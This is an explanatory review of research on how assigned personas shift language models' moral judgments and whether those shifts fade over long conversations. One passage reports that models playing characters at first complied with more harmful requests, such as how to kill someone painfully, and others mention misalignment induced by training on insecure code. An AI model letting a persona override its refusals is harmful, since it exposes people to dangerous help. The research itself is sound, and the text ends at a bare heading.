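# Do persona effects on a language model's moral judgments survive a long conversation?

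## Personas, moral dilemmas and what a model carries from turn to turn

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers and researchers often instruct a model to answer as a particular character, or persona, such as a strict schoolteacher, a left-wing student or a vampire from a novel. Without an assigned persona, the model answers as its default assistant. The same model can give different moral judgments with and without a persona, but most of the evidence for this comes from tests with a single question and a single answer. It is much less clear how the persona's influence changes by the tenth or hundredth message of a real conversation.

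In an invented conversation, a model is told to play a hospital administrator who believes that rules exist for a reason. The user describes a nurse who saw a colleague take leftover antibiotics home for an uninsured neighbour, and asks for a rating from 1 (the nurse should certainly keep quiet) to 7 (she should certainly report it). The model answers 6. Without the persona, it would have answered 4. The user objects that loyalty to a colleague matters more, and the model lowers its rating to 5. The user then describes a second case, in which a student sees a friend copying in an exam, and the model answers 4.

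That last answer has several possible explanations. The persona may have faded, so that the model is answering as the default assistant again. The user's objection may still be affecting the answer, even though it was about the nurse. Or the nurse's case itself may have influenced how the model judged the student, an effect psychologists call priming. The change from 6 to 5 is a separate matter. The model moved toward the user's view without changing sides, and whether it should have moved at all depends on whether the objection contained a morally relevant reason.

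To tell these apart, researchers have to rerun the conversation with one thing changed. Any difference in the last answer comes from the persona if they remove only that, or from the objection if they replace only that with a neutral remark. To isolate the effect of the first case, they can compare a conversation that opens with the nurse, without the objection, to one that opens with a question about train times. No published experiment seems to vary all three on moral questions, so most of the evidence covers one or two of them at a time.

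### What the model receives at each turn

Between one message and the next, a chat model by itself keeps nothing. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the production of a reply as

r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here f is the trained model, which stays the same throughout, and r_t is its reply at turn t. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The user's new message is u_t, and the history h_{t−1} contains all earlier user messages and replies. The system prompt p is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and it is where a persona is usually specified. If p is empty, f gives the default assistant's reply.

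So when the invented model judges the student, the text it receives contains the administrator instruction, the nurse's case, its answer of 6, the objection, its answer of 5, and finally the student's case. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, the developer sends the full history with every request, and the developer may write the earlier assistant messages by hand. A tester can therefore plant a verdict that the model never gave and see whether the model defends it, or give exactly the same history to a model with a persona and a model without one.

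The persona instruction normally comes at the start of this growing input. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also allows a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. A tester could therefore repeat the persona at turn 30 and compare the result with a conversation in which it appeared only once.

Some services store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. This memory is mostly outside the model, which still processes the earlier transcript again for each new request. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and when a developer chains a new request to a stored reply, the company still bills all the earlier input tokens as input.

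The history may, however, hold more than the user can see on the screen, because many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets some of its models receive that reasoning again at later turns. Consumer chatbots may also have a memory feature that adds notes from other conversations, which a tester should switch off. Finally, a conversation no longer fits whole once it exceeds the model's context window, which is 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Only a very long conversation would reach that limit. The longest dialogue that Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated ran to over 100 rounds and about 110,000 tokens, and the model that produced it, Qwen3-4B, has a context window of 262,000.

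### Why researchers use dilemmas without an agreed answer

When a question has a correct answer, a persona that changes a model's verdict also changes its accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether the model's values have changed. Wang and Koch (2026) therefore chose 78 moral dilemmas for *Beyond Sycophancy*. The options in each dilemma can be defended on different values, so a model's position reflects its priorities rather than factual knowledge.

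Researchers have several ways to make sure that a dilemma is open. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 quarrels from an online forum on which human raters were so evenly divided that their average rating was the midpoint of the scale. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a model extract conflicts from classic novels and state the two competing duties as formal constraints. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), models wrote the dilemmas and were instructed to include several plausible options, no obviously correct one, and a two-way choice at the end.

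Models' verdicts on open dilemmas are less stable to begin with. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who was at fault in a quarrel. When a model's verdict already varied between repeated runs, edits to the text were roughly twice as likely to change it. The cases best suited to showing a persona effect are therefore also the ones with the most noise.

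### Recording a verdict

The simplest way to record a judgment is as a choice between two options or among a few labels. This makes it easy to count flips, or changes from one side to the other, but it misses the nurse's move from 6 to 5. The choice can also depend on which option comes first. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues swapped the order, Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases.

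A rating scale detects smaller changes. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), for instance, gives the model a persona description and has it rate two possible actions on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues also used five points, from blaming the author of the post (1) to blaming the others (5), partly hoping to weaken the effect of order. This worked better for GPT-4o than for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Reversing the two actions moved GPT-4o's average from 2.72 to 2.59 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 2.71 to 3.05, past the midpoint of 3.

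Finer still are the probabilities behind the rating. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns every possible next token a score. Wang and Koch take the logarithmic scores ℓ of the digits 1 to 7 and convert them into shares that add up to one:

P(i) = exp(ℓ_i) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_7)]

Two models may both answer 5, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40, and a challenge could lower the first model's probability considerably without changing its answer. Not every company releases these probabilities, so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 Wang and Koch had to ask the same question 20 times and count how often each answer appeared.

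Using first-token probabilities also has a weakness that matters more with newer models. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that these probabilities come before any reasoning, and that models can reach different conclusions when they are allowed to elaborate first. They ran all five of their models with reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons by default, so for a model like that, repeatedly sampling the final answer seems safer, though it takes more compute.

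Free text is the record closest to ordinary use, but it has to be turned into a verdict, usually by a second language model, a practice known as model-as-judge. The judge's reliability depends on how fine the categories are. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had human annotators check 100 such classifications, agreement was 66.1% over five categories of blame and 88.7% on the coarser question of whether the narrator was at fault. Model judges can also be sensitive to order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had Gemma-4 models pick the better of two arguments. On pairs that human raters had scored almost equally, swapping the arguments reversed the 4B model's preference in 35.1% of cases and the 31B model's in 16.6%.

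The format can also change the verdict. On unedited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 22.8% of verdicts changed when the model had to explain before judging instead of after. When they removed the labels and let the models answer freely, 55.0% changed, and the share of answers that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. If a test asks for a number at turn 1 and infers a verdict from free-form conversation at turn 20, the effect of the format could easily look like a fading persona.

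### The persona effect at turn t

With a numerical verdict, the persona effect is a subtraction:

E(t) = average verdict with the persona at turn t − average verdict without it at turn t

The averages are taken over dilemmas and repeated runs. For the nurse, E(1) is 6 − 4 = +2. If the default assistant rates the student's case 3 after the same conversation, E(3) is 4 − 3 = +1. The ratio of a later E to the first is a measure of persistence, but E(1) and E(3) are comparable only if the same dilemmas appear at early and late turns, in different runs. Here the ratio is 1/2, which may not mean that half of the effect has gone, because the student's case might have shown an effect of only +1 in a fresh conversation too.

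In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona and 2.72 over 100 randomly drawn personas, so the first-turn effect, E(1), is about −0.14, which means slightly more blame for the author. Swapping the two actions moved the same average by almost as much, 0.13. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average over many personas, so a single persona may have a much larger effect. LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B-A22B scored higher with personas than without, so pooling them with GPT-4o would cancel some of the effect the test is meant to detect.

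The default assistant isn't a neutral baseline either. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard questionnaire on moral values. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.00 on the questions about harm and care, compared with an average of 4.11 across the models tested. The baseline can also change during a conversation. If the persona's average verdict stays at 6 while the default assistant's drifts from 4 to 5, the difference between them, E(t), halves from 2 to 1. Studies should therefore report both averages alongside the difference.

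An average can show a ranking that appears in none of the individual tests. Wasson and colleagues had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, in twelve sets of cases. Averaged over the sets, the choices of four models gave a clear ranking of moral values. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Similarly, an E(t) of +1 may mean that every dilemma moved by one point, or that half of them moved by two and the rest did not move.

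The formula doesn't specify which conversation history the model without the persona gets. If that model builds up its own answers, E(t) includes the persona's influence through earlier verdicts, which is what a user would experience. If both versions receive the same prewritten answers, E(t) isolates the effect the system prompt still has by itself at that point. The two values could well differ.

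### Consistency over runs, wordings and turns

A verdict can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. One respect is consistency over runs, which is agreement between exact repetitions of a test. Repetitions can differ because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each post three times and found that the verdict changed between runs on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. A persona's effect has to be judged against these rates. If a persona flips 10% of verdicts, it has affected GPT-4.1, but the flips in DeepSeek V3 may be only random variation.

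A model is consistent over wordings when it gives the same judgment on versions of a case that have the same moral content. In the same experiment, small edits such as changing the weather flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the noise. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. On a smaller sample, Wang and Koch found that a model's most probable rating was identical across three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas, depending on the model, though the ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed.

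*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with contradictions in up to 78% of answer pairs from GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 78% deserves some caution because it is seven pairs out of nine, for one scenario about lying to a mother with dementia, and the versions of that scenario differ in more than wording. One asks whether the lie is morally correct, and another asks whether telling her the truth is.

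Consistency over turns is agreement between a model's verdicts on the same case at different points in a conversation. The wording of the case stays fixed while the history changes. A good test at turn 30 uses a case that is new to that conversation but that the model has judged at turn 1 of another. Asking about the nurse again would be a poor test, because the model could copy its earlier answer from the history.

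A model can become more consistent in one way without becoming less likely to side with the user. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma-4 4B to argue moral cases, the rate at which it changed its answer when the options were reversed fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when each side of the same conflict told the story, the model agreed with both in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

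A single-turn test leaves h empty, so it measures only E(1). It can't distinguish a persona whose effect stays at +2 for thirty turns from one whose effect starts at +2 and falls to 0. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that research on personas has overwhelmingly used such tests. They ran long dialogues with seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that answers under a persona grew more like the default assistant's as the conversation went on. They measured personality traits, style, role knowledge, instruction following and refusals, but not verdicts on moral dilemmas. It is reasonable to guess that a persona's effect on moral verdicts fades in the same way, but a model might stop speaking like the persona long before it stops applying the persona's priorities, or the reverse.

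## How an assigned persona changes the first moral answer

A persona's influence can fade only if the persona changed the model's first answers. The most thorough measurement of this initial effect is in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, by Davi Costa, Felippe Alves and Renato Vicente. They had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used survey in moral psychology, under 100 personas. They asked each question separately, with no earlier conversation.

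The questionnaire has 30 scored questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In half, the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right or wrong, and in the other half, how much they agree with a moral statement. Averaging the answers gives a score for each of five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

Most of the personas are one-line descriptions that don't mention morality, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora or a retired school principal. The model had to give its rating before its reasons. Each combination of persona and question ran ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, was set low, at 0.1.

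Some personas changed the scores substantially. Without a persona, the 15 models averaged 2.55 on authority and 1.95 on purity. When they played a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December, they averaged 4.58 and 4.40, so the first-turn effects, E(1), were +2.03 and +2.45. The same persona hardly changed the care score (+0.09). The persona of a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray raised the loyalty score from 2.53 to 4.74, and that of a sceptical statistician lowered all five scores, including care by 1.20. Costa, Alves and Vicente chose these three personas as examples because their shifts were large, so a typical persona probably has a smaller effect.

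### Moral susceptibility and moral robustness

To summarise all 100 personas, Costa, Alves and Vicente use two numbers. For persona p and question q, μ_pq is the average rating over the ten runs and σ_pq is the standard deviation, which measures how far the runs scatter around that average. Moral robustness is

R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σ_pq over all personas and questions

Moral susceptibility is

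S = average of τ_q over all questions, where τ_q is the standard deviation of μ_pq across personas

Suppose there are only two personas and one question. If one persona always answers 4 and the other always answers 2, S is 1 and R is infinite. If the first instead alternates between 3 and 5 and the second between 1 and 3, S stays at 1 because their averages are still 4 and 2, but R drops to about 1.

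S compares personas with each other, not with the default assistant, so it isn't the same as the persona effect. If every persona raised an answer by the same two points, S would be 0. R ("moral robustness") covers only repetitions of the same question under the same persona, so it doesn't measure resistance to arguments. Other researchers use "moral robustness" in different senses.

| Model | Robustness R | Run-to-run spread σ̄ (1/R) | Susceptibility S |
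|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
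| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The Claude models are by far the most robust. Claude Sonnet 4.5's spread is equivalent to 97 of every 100 persona-question pairs giving the same answer all ten times, and the other three each giving one answer that is a point off. To match DeepSeek V3's spread, nearly every pair would have to include one answer a point off.

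Model family explains 96% of the variance in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), and model size has no systematic effect. Susceptibility varies much less: the most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible, GPT-4o Mini, and the differences between families could be due to chance (p = 0.14). An earlier abstract of the same study reported that larger models were clearly more susceptible. In the current version, that trend is weak and could also be due to chance (p = 0.15), and larger Grok models are less susceptible than smaller ones.

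Costa, Alves and Vicente infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, the stage in which a company turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that susceptibility depends mainly on the earlier training on large amounts of text. Comparing finished models can't confirm this, because model families differ in many ways at once. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models further on computer code, either secure or with security flaws, and repeated the questionnaire with the same number of personas. Secure code lowered robustness by 60% on average and insecure code by 75%, which supports the inference about robustness. But insecure code also raised susceptibility by 70%, so later training can change susceptibility too. A persona effect measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

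### Which personas move which choices

Whereas the questionnaire covers general considerations, an earlier experiment had models choose who should die. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B with 14 personas in seven opposed pairs, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person".

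For each persona they calculated nine preferences, including sparing the young over the old and people of higher over lower social status. Each preference runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. The distance between two opposed personas, with preferences a and b, is

D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

| Opposed pair | Human participants | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
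| Female, male | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western, Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative, progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Less, more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not religious, very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Higher, lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Political personas changed both GPT models' judgments the most. In GPT-4o, a lot of the 0.48 distance came from social status, rather than from an equal difference of 0.16 in each of the nine preferences. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. In Llama 2, gender and religion had slightly larger effects than politics, but these results are less reliable. Llama 2 gave a clear choice in only 7% of cases with the conservative persona and 6% with the very religious one, and random error tends to make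 these distances look larger than they are.

The type of task matters as well. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models, including Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B, personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. The models then filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in short chats. GPT-4o classified the free text by the traits it expressed. The measure of consistency is entropy:

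H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

P(x) is the share of answers that express trait x, and |X| is the number of traits. H is 0 if every answer expresses the same trait and 1 if the answers divide evenly among all the possible traits.

Political personas were the least consistent in all five models, with H between 0.36 and 0.70 (higher means less consistent). For happy and sad personas, H was between 0 and 0.26. Some of this inconsistency comes from neutral answers, which the measure treats as random. An answer about favourite music, for example, seldom reveals political views. Models were more consistent in surveys, essays and posts than in chat. In chat, they were not significantly more consistent on traits the persona specified than on traits it left open. Adding a second reply made the answers slightly more consistent, but GPT-4o judged both replies together and so had more text to assess.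 Two replies are also too few to show whether a persona weakens over a long conversation.

So a political persona can shift a model's answers a lot when a question touches on politics or status, but have little effect on other questions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, which tested 1,144 personas on eight models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in ratings of everyday moral dilemmas. But ideology was one of 26 attributes in those personas, whereas Kim and colleagues used one attribute at a time. The moral prompt also cast the model as an impartial observer, which may have weakened the persona further.

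### From describing values to judging a case

A persona's questionnaire scores don't determine its verdicts. The hospital administrator might give the highest rating to both respect for authority and care for the sick, but the questionnaire has no question about which should take priority in a case like the nurse's.

Some evidence suggests that a model's questionnaire answers are only loosely connected to its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, a questionnaire on ten basic values and had them choose between actions in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The correlation between the values the models reported and the values behind their choices was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the 47 human participants was only a little higher, at 0.41. This part of the study used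 no personas, so it doesn't show whether a persona that changes the questionnaire answers also changes the choices.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after telling them to be agreeable. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but were hardly more likely to change their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. In a statistical model that tried to detect the persona, the coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the wording of the persona. The coefficient for giving in to the user was between −0.05 and 0.32, and mostly not significant. This is evidence of a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave, but the test measured whether they gave in to a user, not how the persona changed their first answer.

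Huang and colleagues found a much closer connection in their second experiment. They had four models play a person who strongly holds a given value and choose among four actions, one of which expressed that value. When just asked to pick the matching action, the models were right 88.7% of the time. They did only slightly worse in character, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average drop, at 3.9%. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found persona effects carried over from one story to another when the words of the persona description corresponded to actions. In that research, the framing of the story still explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did.

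A persona therefore seems most likely to change a first verdict when its description bears directly on the choice. In the nurse's case, "a hospital administrator who believes that rules exist for a reason" would probably be more likely to change the verdict than "a hospital administrator". Researchers should measure any persona's effect on verdicts directly, since a persona that changes questionnaire scores may not change verdicts.

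Personas can exaggerate the differences between groups of people, so even a large effect on verdicts isn't evidence about real administrators or real conservatives. In the Moral Machine data, human conservatives and progressives were only 0.12 apart, a quarter of the distance between GPT-4o's two personas. Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-4o as a progressive was 1.16 from progressive participants, further than GPT-4o without a persona was from participants overall (0.85). On personality tests, the exaggeration can be extreme. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Qwen3-32B's personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, while differences between human groups are usually below 0.5. Models also add traits that nobody assigned. Among the occupations that Reusens and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 32B, only the economist came out as an introvert. When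 such a persona fades, the model is losing a stereotype, and its answers could become more like those of the people it was meant to represent.

### When the first answer is noisy

To say how much of a persona effect remains at turn 30, researchers need a reliable value for turn 1. With n runs for the persona and n for the default assistant, the standard error of E(1) on one question is

SE = √[(σ_p² + σ₀²)/n]

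where σ_p and σ₀ are the run-to-run spreads with and without the persona. If both equal DeepSeek V3's average of 0.31, ten runs give a standard error of about 0.14. An effect of +2 would still be obvious. But if the measured effect is +0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to +0.47. A measurement of +0.1 at turn 30 would then be compatible with a persona that had lost all of its effect, half of it or none. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's spread of 0.01, the standard error would be only about 0.004.

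Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Averaging over many questions also reduces it, and on the questionnaire even DeepSeek V3's personas differ from each other by more than twice the model's run-to-run spread. But these figures are for a temperature of 0.1. In the five OpenAI models for which Costa, Alves and Vicente could calculate the effect of temperature, robustness fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. The ranking of models may also differ on actual cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models on quarrels from a forum, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict between identical runs less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

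Averages can also hide wide variation in a persona's answers to the same question. After Costa and Vicente trained GPT-4o on insecure code, 109 of 3,000 persona-question pairs had answers at least four points apart on the six-point scale, compared with none before the training. If one conversation continues from a 5 and another from a 1, their later verdicts could differ because of that random difference in the first answer, even if the persona's influence is the same in both.

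Noise can make a persona effect appear to fade. If researchers try many personas and keep those with the largest first-turn effects, some will have been chosen partly by luck. Their effects would probably be smaller if researchers measured them again at turn 1. If the second measurement is at turn 30 instead, the same drop looks as if the effect faded during the conversation. Researchers can avoid this by selecting personas on one set of runs and measuring E(1) on a fresh set.

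## How an assigned persona fades over a long conversation

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether a persona lasts by asking seven models the same questions early and late in a conversation. The models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, and also ran without a persona. In the system prompt, the researchers described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in character even if the user asked whether it was an AI.

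The conversations lasted 102 turns. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about things like its childhood, core values and favourite food. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Each conversation ran twice with the questions in a different order, for a total of 36 per model.

### Ten tests along one conversation

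Generating a new long conversation for every test question would have cost too much. Instead, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each finished conversation at ten points and put the test questions after each cut, a method they call dialogue conditioning. For a conversation of T turns and n cuts, the cuts come after turn

k_i = ⌊i × T/(n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 102 and n = 10, the cuts come after turns 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. The cut at 0 has no history, so it is an ordinary single-turn test.

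At each cut, the model receives the persona instruction, the conversation up to that point and one test question. Its answer isn't added to the conversation, so a question asked after turn 45 can't influence the answer to one asked after turn 56. Every cut uses the same questions, so early and late answers are comparable. A weakness is that all the questions at a cut share the same history. If one conversation takes an odd direction, it affects every answer that follows, and each condition has only two conversations.

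The test questions came from five datasets:

- 44 interview questions that measure personality traits
- between 129 and 272 questions about each character's life and expertise
- 310 general instructions, such as converting a number to binary
- 294 tasks with a constraint that a program can check, such as using four different conjunctions
- 450 requests that sound dangerous, only some of which are

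### What faded

A judge model rated every reply on whether it showed the character's knowledge, matched the character's style and stayed in role. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further in conversations where the user asked for ordinary help than in interviews. The model's personality traits moved away from the character's known profile and towards the default assistant's. Answers to questions about the character's life also got worse, by similar amounts in both kinds of conversation. The persona faded less in larger models, but it faded significantly even in the largest.

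Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured the overall change by searching for groups of words that distinguish a persona's answers from the default assistant's. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played Gaston, for example, "Magnificent" was typical of the persona and "As an AI" of the default. After the full conversation, they found 41% fewer such patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7%), so the two sets of answers had become much harder to tell apart. The count doesn't measure how much the answers differ, however, so this result doesn't mean that 59% of the persona effect remained.

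Of the five datasets, the dangerous-sounding requests are the closest to a moral choice. At the start, models with a persona agreed to more harmful requests than the default assistant did, but over the conversations their refusals rose to around the default's level. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered in character when asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible with no conversation history, but refused after 102 turns. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in the interviews. Models with a persona already refused more of these than the default did at the start, so a simple return to the default wouldn't explain the increase.

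### Whether moral verdicts fade too

None of the five datasets tests a model's verdicts on moral dilemmas, so the claim that a persona's effect on those verdicts fades is an inference. A model could return to its usual refusals, which depend heavily on safety training, while the persona still affects its rating in the nurse's case.

How the tester asks may also matter. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier experiments in which models kept giving answers that fitted the persona when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour in conversation fitted it less and less. A request for a moral rating is a direct question, so the persona's effect on moral ratings might last longer than its effect on conversational style. But the personality interviews in *Persistent Personas?* also used direct questions, and the persona's effect on those answers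 did fade.

The topic of the conversation could also help a moral persona last. A model playing a strict hospital administrator has more chances to express that persona when discussing duty and loyalty than when answering a request for a recipe. If so, a moral conversation would resemble the interviews, where personas faded less.

The closest evidence on moral and political positions comes from debates between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. After every turn, each model rated its own position on a five-point scale. In pairs of different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle in both roles. In some cases, GPT models assigned to oppose became more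 supportive, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. An assigned position can therefore weaken within 20 turns, but these models received counterarguments throughout, so the shift may be a response to those arguments rather than a fading of the instruction.

### Attention to the persona instruction

One proposed cause is that the model gives the persona instruction less weight as more text follows it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each of eight turns, they tested whether the model still followed its own instruction, keeping the test out of the main conversation. Averaged over 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and less, and increasingly followed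 its partner's, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Models of this type use a mechanism called attention. To write the token at position j, the model gives every token so far a weight, and within each of its many "attention heads" the weights add up to one. If the system prompt is m tokens long, its share of the attention is

π(j) = α_j1 + α_j2 + … + α_jm

where α_ji is the weight on token i. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that this share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model simply spread its attention evenly, the share would fall smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. Their mathematical explanation is that a model's own text stays close to what the input already contains, while a user's messages take it in new directions.

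This shows that attention to the system prompt and how well the model follows the instruction decline together, but not that one causes the other. Li and colleagues also tracked attention in only 12 conversations, and in a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. They then used a method called split-softmax to increase the share of attention on the system prompt. It balanced instruction-following and general performance better than two alternatives, one of which was repeating the prompt. This gives some support to the idea that declining attention causes the drift, although extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if a lack of attention hadn't weakened it.

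Personas faded more during ordinary requests than during interviews even when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the two at the same number of tokens, so the content of the conversation must matter as well as its length. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives a related explanation, that models naturally favour recent tokens over distant instructions. If so, a recent answer in Gaston's voice would support the persona, and a recent recipe in the default assistant's voice would weaken it. Because the model's own replies become part of the history, a small loss of character early on could make later losses more likely.

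### The pull of the default assistant

Weaker attention to the instruction doesn't by itself explain why a fading persona gives way to the default assistant and not to random answers.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, with five different prompts per role, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while it processes text. The largest difference between roles ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the default assistant was almost at the consultant end. They define the Assistant Axis as the direction

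v = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across fully played roles

Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction in the activations changed how readily the models took on a role. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the default, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. So for roles like this, the default can limit the persona from the first turn.

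Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that lost its persona instruction because of a software fault. The program around the model sent the instruction with the first request of a session but not with later ones, although it kept sending the conversation history. After a series of automated status checks, the agent began to treat Paul as someone else. In a controlled repetition, 37 of 40 sessions without the instruction failed, compared with none of the 20 that received it every time. Failures were no more common after 15 status checks than after one, so the repeated checks didn't gradually weaken the persona.

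When the persona instruction went missing after a conversation rich in the persona, rather than after a status check, none of 20 sessions showed the change of identity. The conversation history alone can therefore maintain a persona for a while. This fits the difference between interviews and ordinary requests in *Persistent Personas?*, but it comes from one persona on one model, and the test removed the instruction completely rather than leaving it far back in the input. A study of fading could easily remove the instruction by mistake, if its testing software sends the persona only once. The result would then measure the effect of the missing instruction and would be weak evidence about the effect of conversation length.

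### Drift in the default assistant

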